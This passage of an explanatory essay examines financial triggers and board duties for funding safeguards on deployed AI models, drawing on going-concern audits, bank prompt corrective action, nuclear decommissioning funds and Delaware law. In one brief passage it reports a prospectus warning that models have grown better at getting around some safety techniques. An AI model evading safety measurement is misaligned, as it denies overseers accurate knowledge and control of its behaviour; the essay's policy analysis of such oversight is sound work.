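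Halting a model can also make a company fail the test. Under the IFRS Foundation's guidance, managers may need to consider the effects of a temporary shutdown and of possible government restrictions. If the invented developer halted a model and lost $2 billion in fees, with no other savings, its $500 million margin would become a $1.5 billion shortfall. It would have to report substantial doubt because it had acted cautiously, while a rival that cut its safeguards and kept its model running could report none.

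### Testing the safety programme alone

A board could instead ask the same questions about the safety programme alone, such as whether money already committed covers its cost for the next year. This is an illustration, and none of the four standards requires it.

The board would start with the safeguards that the model's safety case relies on and add up their cost over the next 12 months, which is $3 billion in the example. It would then count only money already committed to the programme, such as a reserve or prepaid contracts, and exclude general cash. Suppose the developer has put $2 billion into a reserve for safety. The programme is $1 billion short, so there is substantial doubt about it even though the company as a whole has passed the going-concern test.

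As in the accounting test, the board would have to have approved any plan to close the gap, and the plan would have to be likely to happen and likely to work. As a new condition, the developer could not close the gap by removing safeguards that the safety case still needs.

The developer might instead cut $1 billion from training and commit the money to the reserve, and it would then pass both tests. If its training costs are mostly fixed by contract, it could restrict access to the model until adequate safeguards cost only $2 billion. That works as long as it loses no more than $500 million in fees from the restriction. If it loses $800 million, the programme is fully funded but the company is $300 million short, and the board must raise more money, find other savings or prepare to close the service in an orderly way.

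The adapted test would expose a choice that the ordinary test conceals, but it has weaknesses. The managers estimating the programme's cost would also want it to look affordable. Someone independent would need to check their estimate, as auditors check a cash forecast, but most financial auditors don't know how many reviewers a model needs. The estimate could also be out of date well before the year ends, so a board would probably have to repeat the exercise about once a month, and after any large change in the model's use.

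The test would also need a consequence beyond disclosure, which is all the accounting standards require. Disclosure helps investors because they can sell their shares, but it gives members of the public no way to protect themselves from a poorly monitored model.

### How often the warnings are right

The going-concern test has a mixed record even at predicting a company's own failure. Carson, Fargher and Geiger reviewed the earlier research in *Audit reporting for going-concern uncertainty* (2013). *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* (2021) extended their review to work available by September 2019 and still described going-concern reporting as one of the hardest problems auditors face.

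Auditors fail to warn of about half of all bankruptcies. In *Changes in auditing/accounting standards and auditor's going concern reporting*, Ryu and Clifton looked at the audit opinions that 462 US companies received within roughly 15 months before going bankrupt between 1990 and March 2020. Auditors had warned about 227 of the companies, or 49.1%, and had given the other 235 clean opinions. Ryu and Clifton said that none of the studies published between 1970 and 2005 had found a rate above 49.8%.

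The four largest audit firms warned about 42.9% of their bankrupt clients, compared with 61.7% for other auditors. Large audit firms tend to have financially healthier clients, so the gap may partly reflect this difference in clients. It is still relevant here because a frontier developer is more likely to resemble a large firm's clients than a small firm's.

These results did not noticeably improve after the 2014 accounting rule. In the 2017–2019 audit period, the largest firms had warned about 9 of their 34 bankrupt clients and other auditors about 21 of 32, or about 45% overall. The numbers are small and the study cannot isolate the rule's effect, but it gives no reason to think the rule solved the problem.

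Most companies that receive a going-concern warning avoid bankruptcy for at least a year. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* examined 2,921 first-time warnings in the United States from 1999 to 2015 and found that 16.8% of the companies entered bankruptcy within one year. Some of the others may have closed or been sold without going through bankruptcy. Auditors cited poor profitability in 81% of the warnings but a cash shortage, which is the more urgent problem for safeguards, in only 56%.

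Suppose a regulator required developers to halt their models whenever an auditor issued a first warning. If developers resembled the companies in these studies, about 83 of every 100 halts would affect a company that did not go bankrupt within the year, and about half of all bankruptcies would happen without a halt. But developers may well differ from those companies. No study has sampled frontier AI companies, and few companies of any kind have such large computing commitments or such ready access to investors.

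These figures also track only bankruptcy, so they don't show how often a financial warning comes before a failure of safeguards. A company that receives a warning and avoids bankruptcy might still let its safeguards fail, because some of the surviving companies presumably survived by cutting costs.

### Whether a warning causes the failure

Managers often object that a warning can bring about the failure it predicts. In the invented example, suppose the auditor rejects the cut to safety staff as unworkable and issues a warning, which allows the bank to withdraw the credit line under its terms. If the bank does, the $500 million gap that led to the warning grows to $3.5 billion. Customers might then leave too, a particular danger for a developer like Anthropic, whose business customers can often leave at short notice.

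There is some evidence for this effect. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* compared companies that had received warnings with similarly distressed companies that had not, and found that the warned companies were more likely to declare bankruptcy. The effect was stronger around the corporate governance scandals and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that followed them, but not around the global financial crisis.

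This comparison is inconclusive because auditors see information that researchers do not. The companies they warned about may already have been in worse shape in ways that published figures did not show. The survival rate also suggests that a warning rarely leads to failure within a year.

Investors often seem to anticipate the warning as well. *Does the market know?* found that in the 30 days before a warning, shares in the affected companies did 9.98% worse than those of matched distressed companies, and that short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, increased their activity. If lenders are similarly well informed, the warning may tell them little they had not already guessed. But a formal warning can give a bank a contractual right to withdraw credit, which suspicion alone would not. The effect is probably real for some companies, but its size is uncertain.

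The belief that warnings cause failure can itself make warnings less reliable. *Going-concern judgments* reports an experiment in which participants played auditors and clients. Auditors forecast whether their clients would survive and signalled whether a warning was coming, and clients could switch auditors. When a warning could itself cause failure, auditors issued fewer warnings and clients switched more often.

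Tying a halt to the audit report would add to the pressure on auditors not to issue a going-concern warning, because the developer would then lose its income from the model as well as some of its access to credit. It would be safer to tie the halt to a figure that doesn't depend on judging whether the company will survive, such as the number of months of safety work it has already funded.

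## Financial triggers fixed in advance

People who favour binding financial triggers worry that boards will keep putting off a decision once money runs short, because a developer in trouble can nearly always give a decent reason to wait, such as a funding round that should close next month. Suppose investors have a 40% chance of signing in any given month. Waiting one more month looks sensible at each board meeting, but about 13% of developers in that position would still have no new funding after four months, and their safeguards might have been shrinking the whole time.

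While the company is financially sound, its board could agree to restrict the model if the company ever has less than a set number of months of funding for safety work. Managers would then have a reason to keep funding well above that level, and customers would know what to expect if it fell below. The employee who reports the shortfall would only have to state a number, which takes less courage than telling the chief executive that the model has become unsafe.

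A company that sets its own trigger can remove it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A trigger can bind a developer in financial trouble only if someone outside the company can enforce it. US banks and nuclear plants work under rules of this kind. No such rule is known to be in force for AI developers, so the comparison with banks and nuclear plants is only an analogy.

### Why US banks have triggers

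US bank regulators once had wide discretion over how to deal with struggling banks. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases of banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. It found that regulators preferred to work informally with the banks, and that in about half of the cases the process neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the causes of the problem.

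GAO concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, but this doesn't prove that those powers caused the improvement, because regulators chose where to use them. GAO called for a "tripwire system", and in December 1991 Congress passed the rules now known as prompt corrective action.

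### How prompt corrective action works

The trigger is a bank's capital, roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital first. If a bank with $100 million in assets and $6 million in capital loses $3 million on bad loans, the owners bear the whole loss, and the bank's capital falls from 6% of its assets to about 3.1%. Its depositors lose nothing.

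Regulators sort banks into five categories. The table gives the main ratios from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The first three ratios compare different kinds of capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. The leverage ratio does not adjust for risk.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage |
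|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

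A bank must pass all four tests to be well or adequately capitalised, so the bank in the example has become undercapitalised on leverage alone.

An undercapitalised bank cannot pay dividends, must limit its growth, and needs approval to buy other companies, open branches or enter new lines of business. It generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. The U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title lets regulators accept the plan only if it rests on realistic assumptions, is likely to succeed and would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee, up to a limit, that the bank will follow the plan.

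If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalised, or fails to produce or follow an acceptable plan, its regulator must take at least one stronger measure. By default, the regulator makes the bank sell new shares or merge, restricts its dealings with affiliated companies and caps the interest it pays on deposits. The regulator can also order the bank to shrink, stop risky activities or dismiss directors. Senior executives can't receive bonuses or pay rises without approval.

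Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator to take it over. The regulator may choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that would work better. This decision expires after at most 90 days, when the regulator must justify it again or appoint someone. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that is solvent, following its plan and improving on several measures, if the heads of both agencies also certify in writing that it is not expected to fail.

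The rule therefore leaves room for judgement, but regulators who want to delay need a second agency's consent and must justify the delay again every three months. The threshold is set above zero because closing a bank while it still has some capital gives regulators a chance of repaying depositors without drawing on the insurance fund.

### How the bank triggers performed

The 2008 financial crisis was the first hard test of the triggers. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010, and that 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without first entering the process. The trigger missed about 8% of the failures, whereas auditors fail to warn of about half of all company bankruptcies. About 47% of the flagged banks failed during the period, compared with 17% of companies within a year of a first going-concern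 warning. However, the bank figures cover a severe crisis and, for many banks, a longer time.

The warnings came too late to prevent losses. All 270 banks that failed cost the insurance fund money, and their losses as a share of assets were similar to those of banks that had failed without entering the process. Nearly half of the 270 had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Of the 299 that survived, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and off the list. Regulators told GAO that the process had still helped them close banks in an orderly way and had encouraged banks to raise capital.

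GAO blamed the use of capital as the measure. Trouble with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appears before its capital falls, and by the time capital falls the bank may be beyond saving. Measures of loan quality and available cash predicted failure well and did better at identifying the banks that had failed without entering the process. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, for over a year on average, but in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days.

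A separate review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that regulators had applied the rules appropriately and that relying on capital had inherent limits. Regulators raised the capital ratios in 2013, but according to GAO, by June 2015 they had not added triggers based on anything other than capital.

Silicon Valley Bank then failed in March 2023. Its assets had grown from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the bank put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose, and that it had removed its hedges. A bank generally doesn't record a fall in a bond's market price as a loss if it intends to hold the bond until it matures. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate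 Banking Committee that Silicon Valley Bank was probably insolvent at market prices by early March.

Supervisors downgraded the bank in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action that August, but hadn't finished it when the bank failed, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation*. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March, and a 90-day deadline is of little use in a run that fast.

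The case is a problem for anyone designing a trigger for AI, because the bank was in real danger that its accounts did not show, while Anthropic's huge accounting loss was largely a false alarm.

After the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which may cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) again urged Congress to require triggers that don't depend on capital, such as poor management or exposure to interest rates. Congress had not done so by February 2026. Kupiec thought regulators already had "ample powers" to fix any serious problem they found. That may be true, but GAO described the same situation in 1991, when regulators had strong powers and often chose not to use them. More powers would not have helped much in either period, but a rule requiring regulators to use their existing powers might have.

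### Nuclear decommissioning funds

A nuclear plant needs a great deal of money after it stops earning any, because somebody must dismantle it and deal with the radioactive waste. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore makes operators arrange the money beforehand. Section 50.75 of its rules, the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, sets a minimum based on the type of reactor and its heat output in megawatts, *P*. For a pressurised-water reactor between 1,200 and 3,400 megawatts, the minimum in millions of January 1986 dollars is:

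75 + 0.0088 × *P*

Larger reactors of this type need $105 million. Boiling-water reactors need 104 + 0.009 × *P*, or $135 million above 3,400 megawatts. The operator then updates the figure every year by multiplying it by at least:

0.65 × *L* + 0.13 × *E* + 0.22 × *B*

Here *L*, *E* and *B* are the factors by which the costs of labour, energy and waste burial have risen since 1986. The base amount for a 3,000-megawatt pressurised-water reactor is $101.4 million. If labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial ten times as much (invented figures), the multiplier is 4.54 and the minimum the operator must set aside is about $460 million.

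The operator can pay in advance, build up a fund over time if it has a suitable source of income, or obtain a guarantee or insurance. A fund must be kept separate from the operator's assets and outside its administrative control. The NRC's *Decommissioning Trust Provisions* (2002) tightened the trust terms for plants that could no longer rely on regulated prices or compulsory customer charges. Operators report on their funds at least every two years, and every year once a plant is within five years of closing, has closed early or is part of a merger. The eCFR's *Reporting and recordkeeping requirements* set a similar two-year interval under the separate Part 53 rules for commercial reactors.

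A shortfall leads to a milder response than in banking. The NRC can review how fast the fund is growing and take further action case by case, including changing the operator's schedule for building up the fund. Section 50.75 sets no minimum fund balance below which the plant must automatically shut down.

This flexibility is reasonable when an operator has decades to catch up, since funds often miss their targets gradually because of small errors in the assumptions. The NRC lets many operators assume investment growth of up to 2% a year above inflation. Over 20 years, $300 million grows to about $446 million at that rate, but to only $366 million at 1%. The $80 million gap opens slowly, so it should show up in the two-yearly reports in time. An AI developer that spends its safety budget month by month could exhaust it between two such reports.

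The fund also pays only for closing the plant and cleaning up afterwards. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is a funded wind-down plan. A developer that copied the nuclear rule exactly could therefore have all the money it needs to close its service but none to monitor the model until then.

### Insurance, reserves and bonds for AI

Nuclear law also covers harm to outsiders. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the US nuclear industry must pay for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers that document their risks thoroughly, and that a similar liability cap could encourage developers to take part.

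Their proposal would take effect when a developer sought certification, regardless of its finances. It contains no duty to halt a model when money runs short, and a cap could weaken the incentive to spend on safety once a developer has qualified. To deal with a major loss, a regulator would need to attach a financial trigger to one of the available instruments. The table gives hypothetical examples modeled on the nuclear and banking rules.

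| Instrument | What the money pays for | What would set off action |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Compensation for people harmed | The insurer cancels the policy or declines to renew it |
| Reserve | Monitoring, review and other safeguards | The account falls below a set number of months' cost |
| Bond | The same safeguards, paid for by a guarantor | The guarantor withdraws and the developer finds no replacement |
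| Funded wind-down plan | An orderly end to the service, and guarding the stored model | The money left falls to the cost of closing |

The nuclear rules are a model for writing a bond that still pays out in a crisis. A guarantee written for a fixed term must renew automatically unless the guarantor gives at least 90 days' notice. If the operator can't provide an acceptable replacement within 30 days of that notice, the guarantor must pay the full amount into the trust before the guarantee expires, without proof that the operator has defaulted.

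An AI developer's guarantor would probably try to withdraw just as the company got into difficulty, and under these terms its withdrawal would release the money. The developer would have to buy the bond while it was still financially sound, since few guarantors would offer such terms to a company already in trouble.

### Harm larger than the company

All of these instruments work less well when a model could do more damage than its developer could pay for. Imagine a developer worth $20 billion whose model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $200 million a year. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion a year but the company's expected loss by only $100 million. A company that considered only its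 own money would not buy it.

Insurance only partly closes the gap. If the developer had to buy another $50 billion of cover, and the insurer charged a premium equal to its expected payout, the safeguard would cut the premium by $250 million a year, but the total saving would still be only $350 million. This assumes the insurer can tell how much the safeguard helps, but insurers have little experience of AI disasters to judge from.

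Anthropic has told investors that it may be unable to obtain enough insurance. Its prospectus warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to insure a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The prospectus also warns that Anthropic's ability to measure how well its models are aligned with its intentions may decline, because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If that happens, insurers would struggle to price the risk fairly.

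No developer could comply with a law that required insurance for the full possible harm, so such a law would amount to a ban. If the law required only as much insurance as insurers would sell, the public would bear the rest, as it does under the Price-Anderson Act. Kierans and colleagues point out that the Act's liability cap limits what a nuclear operator pays but not the harm an accident can do. Lawmakers would also have to specify which harms a policy must cover, because a developer could otherwise comply by buying a policy that excluded damage caused by AI.

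Compulsory insurance might still be useful for smaller incidents, and an insurer's refusal to renew would be an informative warning. But insurers sometimes leave a market because of losses elsewhere, so making a refusal to renew an automatic trigger would shut down some models with sound safeguards.

### Why bank capital is a poor model

A bank's capital directly protects depositors and the insurance fund, whose losses are the main harm regulators want to prevent. Each dollar of capital can absorb a dollar of those losses. When the capital ratio falls, so does the protection, at least if the accounts are accurate.

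A minimum capital ratio would make AI developers financially stronger, but we would have little reason to think that it made their models safer. If somebody uses a badly monitored model to help start an epidemic, the developer's money can compensate some of the survivors but can't undo the deaths.

The nuclear fund is a better model because the money is tied to a particular task. For a deployed model, the equivalent measure would be the number of months of safeguards that the developer has already paid for:

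months funded = money in a separate safety account ÷ monthly cost of the safeguards the safety case requires

The developer in the going-concern example had a $2 billion reserve and a safety programme costing $3 billion a year, or $250 million a month. It therefore had eight months funded. A set of triggers modelled on prompt corrective action might look like this, with thresholds chosen only to show the mechanism:

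| Months funded | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 12 or more | Nothing |
| 8 to 12 | Stop paying dividends, and submit a plan within 45 days that refills the account without weakening any safeguard |
| 4 to 8 | Restrict access until the safeguards still needed are funded for at least 8 months |
| Under 4 | Close the service within 90 days, unless an outside body agrees in writing to another course for up to 90 days |

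When the account can cover only eight more months of safeguards, the developer must produce a plan. If it adds no money and pays for its safeguards from the account, a month later it has $1.75 billion, enough for seven months, and must restrict access. Suppose the restriction reduces the danger enough to lower the monthly cost of adequate safeguards to $175 million. The same $1.75 billion then lasts ten months.

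The last threshold depends on the cost of closing. Ninety days of full safeguards would cost $750 million, and guarding the stored model afterwards might cost another $200 million. The total of $950 million equals 3.8 months of spending at the same rate as those ninety days. If the threshold were two months, the developer would start closing with $500 million and run out of money before it finished.

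Setting aside a year's safety funding would be a heavy burden on a small developer, which might have to offer a narrower service or buy a bond. Some people would call that unfair to newcomers, but it's reasonable to ask why a developer that can't fund its safeguards for a year should offer a dangerous model without limits.

### How developers could game the measure

The easiest way for a developer to avoid the restrictions is to lower its estimate of what the safeguards cost. If it persuades itself that $150 million a month is enough, its $2 billion lasts more than 13 months and no restrictions apply. A regulator could set a floor for the estimate, as the NRC does, perhaps a fixed amount plus a further amount for each million sessions, adjusted for wages and the price of computing power. This formula would be cruder for AI models than for reactors of the same type, which have much in common,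 because the cost of guarding a model depends on its abilities and on attackers who keep changing their methods. An outside specialist would still have to check whether the true cost was above the floor.

A developer could also borrow money just before the reporting date and repay it the next day. The 270-day test in US banking law guards against this by averaging the relevant figures over every business day in the quarter. The safety account could use the same method.

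The account might hold assets that lose value when the developer needs them, such as its own shares or those of a supplier that depends on it. For many operators that are not electric utilities, the NRC forbids the fund's trustee from investing in the operator's securities or those of other reactor owners. The rule for AI developers should be at least as strict, because the largest developers, chip makers and cloud companies have invested heavily in one another. A guarantee from a cloud company would be worth little if the same fall in AI spending hurt both that company and the developer.

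Relabelling other spending as safety work would be harder to stop. Managers could charge ordinary engineering to the safety account, or count staff as reviewers who mostly do other work. A trustee could refuse to pay without itemised bills, but it would need technical advice to tell whether the billed work was a safeguard.

Even an honest account can be full while the safeguards are failing. Experienced reviewers might leave faster than the company can replace them, so that a developer with 12 months of funding reviews only 60% of its flagged sessions. The developer should therefore add triggers that respond before the main financial measure does, as GAO has urged bank regulators to do since 2011. These could include a fall in review coverage, an expired safety test or a cancelled contract with outside testers. Any one of them should require a restriction, even if the account is still full.

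## Leaving the decision to the board

Anyone who writes a trigger has to guess what the next crisis will look like. Net losses were a false alarm at Anthropic, and capital ratios did not reveal the danger at Silicon Valley Bank. People who would leave the decision to the board expect more failures like these, because money can run short in too many ways for a rule to cover and directors can consider things that a formula leaves out.

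Suppose a developer's safety account falls below four months' funding, which under the hypothetical triggers above would require it to close the service within 90 days. Its directors know that an investor is contractually bound to pay in three weeks, that no reviewers have left, and that hospitals use the model to detect break-ins on their networks. Closing would probably do more harm than good, and a board with discretion could keep the service open. It could also be stricter than the triggers by restricting a model whose safeguards are failing even though the safety account is full.

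Directors can also choose the remedy, such as cutting training, selling part of the business or restricting access.

But a board with this discretion can also put off the decision while it waits for another funding round. The case for discretion therefore depends on whether directors must examine the safeguards and act on what they find.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware. Under the state's business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, a court will not replace the directors' decision with its own, however badly things turned out.

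A board that studies its safety shortfall and questions the head of safety would normally have this protection whether it then halts the model or keeps it running. Delaware also allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

The business judgment rule protects decisions, so it doesn't protect directors who never considered the problem. Their failure falls under a separate duty of oversight. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, which the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors act in bad faith if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting on legal compliance, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. For years, courts dismissed most such cases early, and shareholders rarely won. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream, made the duty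 more demanding.

### Marchand v. Barnhill

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream, so its business depended on that ice cream being safe to eat. Inspectors repeatedly found sanitation problems at its plants, and in 2013 and 2014 its managers received positive tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill. The board's minutes do not show that anyone told the directors about these findings.

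In early 2015 health officials found listeria in Blue Bell's products. The company recalled a few of them, and the board left the response to management. Three people died in the outbreak. Blue Bell then recalled everything it sold, stopped production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It ran short of cash and had to accept an outside investment that diluted its existing shareholders.

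One of those shareholders, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and two executives. The trial court dismissed the case, partly because Blue Bell had safety manuals and outside inspections, and its managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The manuals and inspections belonged to management, and the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system of its own. The board had no committee for food safety, no set times for discussing it, and no procedure that required managers to report bad results to it.

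The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level system for monitoring the company's central compliance risks. For Blue Bell, food safety was "mission critical". The court ruled only that the case could proceed, not that the directors were liable, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

The court also doubted that one director could judge the chief executive impartially, because the director owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also helped to get a college building named after him. A board of a founder's old friends might have similar trouble judging a proposal to switch off the founder's product.

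Two years later a Delaware court applied *Marchand* to Boeing. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing's directors kept the aircraft in service, and a second one crashed in March 2019. The court allowed a claim to proceed that the board had no real system for overseeing aircraft safety and had ignored the warning from the first crash. That case also settled, for $237.5 million. It resembles the decision about a deployed model more closely than the Blue Bell case does, because customers were already using the product and the directors had to decide whether to ground it.

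*Marchand* gives shareholders an argument against directors of an AI developer who cut the safety budget by a third and never ask which safeguards they have lost. But directors who receive a weekly report on review coverage, discuss it and decide to keep the model running at 60% coverage have done most of what the case requires. The court did not say how much listeria should stop a production line, so the case gives boards no threshold for halting a model.

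The duty is also firmest where a safety law applies to the company. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on mortgage securities, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to treat a failure to foresee business risk as a failure of oversight. AI developers are subject to far fewer detailed safety rules than food and aircraft makers. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says California can penalise OpenAI if it fails to follow its own published *Frontier Governance Framework*. Delaware directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, so a safeguard promised in that document should be harder to cut than one the company provides voluntarily.

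Blue Bell's cash crisis came after it halted production, so a financial trigger would not have prevented the deaths. A board that received the test results could have stopped production earlier and probably more cheaply.

### The balancing duty and who can enforce it

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may spend money on safety, but they generally have to justify it as ultimately good for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors can therefore halt a profitable model without having to claim that doing so will benefit shareholders financially.

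The directors can also decide not to halt the model. The statute doesn't rank the three interests, and The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, notes that the board decides how to weigh them. The directors satisfy the statute if their decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board that kept an under-monitored model running to save the company could say it had weighed the danger against its investors' money and its future research.

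People harmed by the model may have ordinary injury claims, but they cannot sue over that balance. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can bring such a case, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

Anthropic's listing therefore made enforcement much easier. At the opening price of $111.50, about 18,000 shares would be enough to sue. OpenAI isn't listed, so its shareholders would need a 2% holding. Not For Private Gain valued the nonprofit parent's stake, about a quarter of the business, at close to $200 billion. At that valuation 2% would cost around $16 billion, and few people who can afford that will sue to make the company earn less.

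### When the company is nearly insolvent

In Delaware, directors mostly do not have to start working for the creditors when a company gets into trouble, though people often assume they do. In *Gheewalla* (2007), an organisation that held radio licences had agreed to sell rights in them to Clearwire, a start-up that then ran out of money. The organisation sued directors whom Goldman Sachs had placed on Clearwire's board. The Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors cannot sue directors directly for breach of fiduciary duty, whether the company is insolvent or only close to it. While the company is solvent, its directors serve the company and its shareholders. Once it is insolvent, creditors can bring a claim on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

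Delaware directors do not have to close an insolvent business just because its losses may grow. The Court of Chancery confirmed in *Quadrant v. Vertin* (2015) that they may keep operating it in a good-faith attempt to return it to solvency.

British law requires directors to consider creditors sooner. *BTI v Sequana* (2022) concerned AWA, a company that paid its parent a €135 million dividend in 2009. AWA was solvent at the time but faced an uncertain bill for cleaning up a polluted river in Wisconsin, and it entered insolvency proceedings almost ten years later. The UK Supreme Court held that directors must consider creditors' interests once they know, or ought to know, that the company is insolvent or close to it, or that insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. Those interests carry more weight as the company's position worsens, and they come first once insolvent liquidation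 or administration is inevitable. A real but distant risk of insolvency isn't enough, so the claim over the dividend failed.

A director of a British company can also be personally liable for wrongful trading under the Insolvency Act 1986. This applies if the director knew, or should have concluded, that the company had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation or administration, and then failed to take every step to minimise creditors' losses. These British rules would matter mainly to the UK subsidiaries of Anthropic and OpenAI.

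All these rules protect money. The table illustrates what that means for safeguards, using invented monthly figures for an insolvent developer with two models. It leaves out computing bills that the developer must pay in any case.

| $ million a month | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | 400 | 200 |
| Avoidable costs other than safeguards | 190 | 170 |
| Safeguards | 60 | 60 |
| **Result with safeguards** | **+150** | **−30** |
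| **Result without safeguards** | **+210** | **+30** |
| **Result if halted** | **0** | **0** |

If the safeguards stay, creditors want the developer to run Model A and halt Model B. If the developer can drop the safeguards, creditors gain most when it runs both models. The table does not show which model is more dangerous.

A careful director would count the cost of a possible disaster, since its victims could claim against the company. But existing creditors can lose no more than the company has left, so they may gain from dropping the safeguards even when the expected harm to the public is greater than the saving. A trustee who takes over in bankruptcy will face much the same calculation.

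### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Trust can also remove those four. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the aim as keeping the company's governance in line with its mission.

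The trust can't halt a model or dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust acts only through the directors it chooses. Those directors have the same balancing duty as other directors, so they must still weigh shareholders' returns. If they refused to halt a model the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees would have to replace them and hope the new directors acted in time.

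A vacant board seat could make a tied vote possible. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided a three-to-three split. Anthropic was expected to amend the charter again when it went public, and the tie-break may have changed.

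The board also has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, named its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both of their seats. Blue Bell had no such committee, but a committee can only work with the information that managers give it.

The seven co-founders hold most other votes through their own company, which has a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a majority decides, so four people can outvote all public shareholders combined.

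This should help a board that wants to halt a model. Investors who dislike the lost income can sell their shares, but they cannot vote the directors out. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that Anthropic has also warned them that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests over the short, medium or long term. That warning would make it hard for a shareholder who sued after a costly halt to claim surprise.

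It's less clear who can overrule the trust. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), advisers who helped design the trust wrote that a large enough majority of stockholders could override the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. Fortune (June 2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. But loops found nothing in the October charter that let shareholders do this without the trust's consent, and inferred that the power must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

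These accounts may describe different stages of the structure, or separate ways of doing the same thing. If thezvi's reading is right, the people who could overrule the trust during a cash crisis would include those whose jobs were at risk. Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, and the founders have pledged 80% of their own equity, so personal greed may be less of a problem than at most companies. But a falling share price would also reduce the value of their donations, and people who believe their company is good for the world can find sincere reasons to keep it operating.

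AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The complaint is still fair while the agreement is secret. thezvi expects the trust to take over once enough founders leave, but sees it as a body more for good governance than for AI safety.

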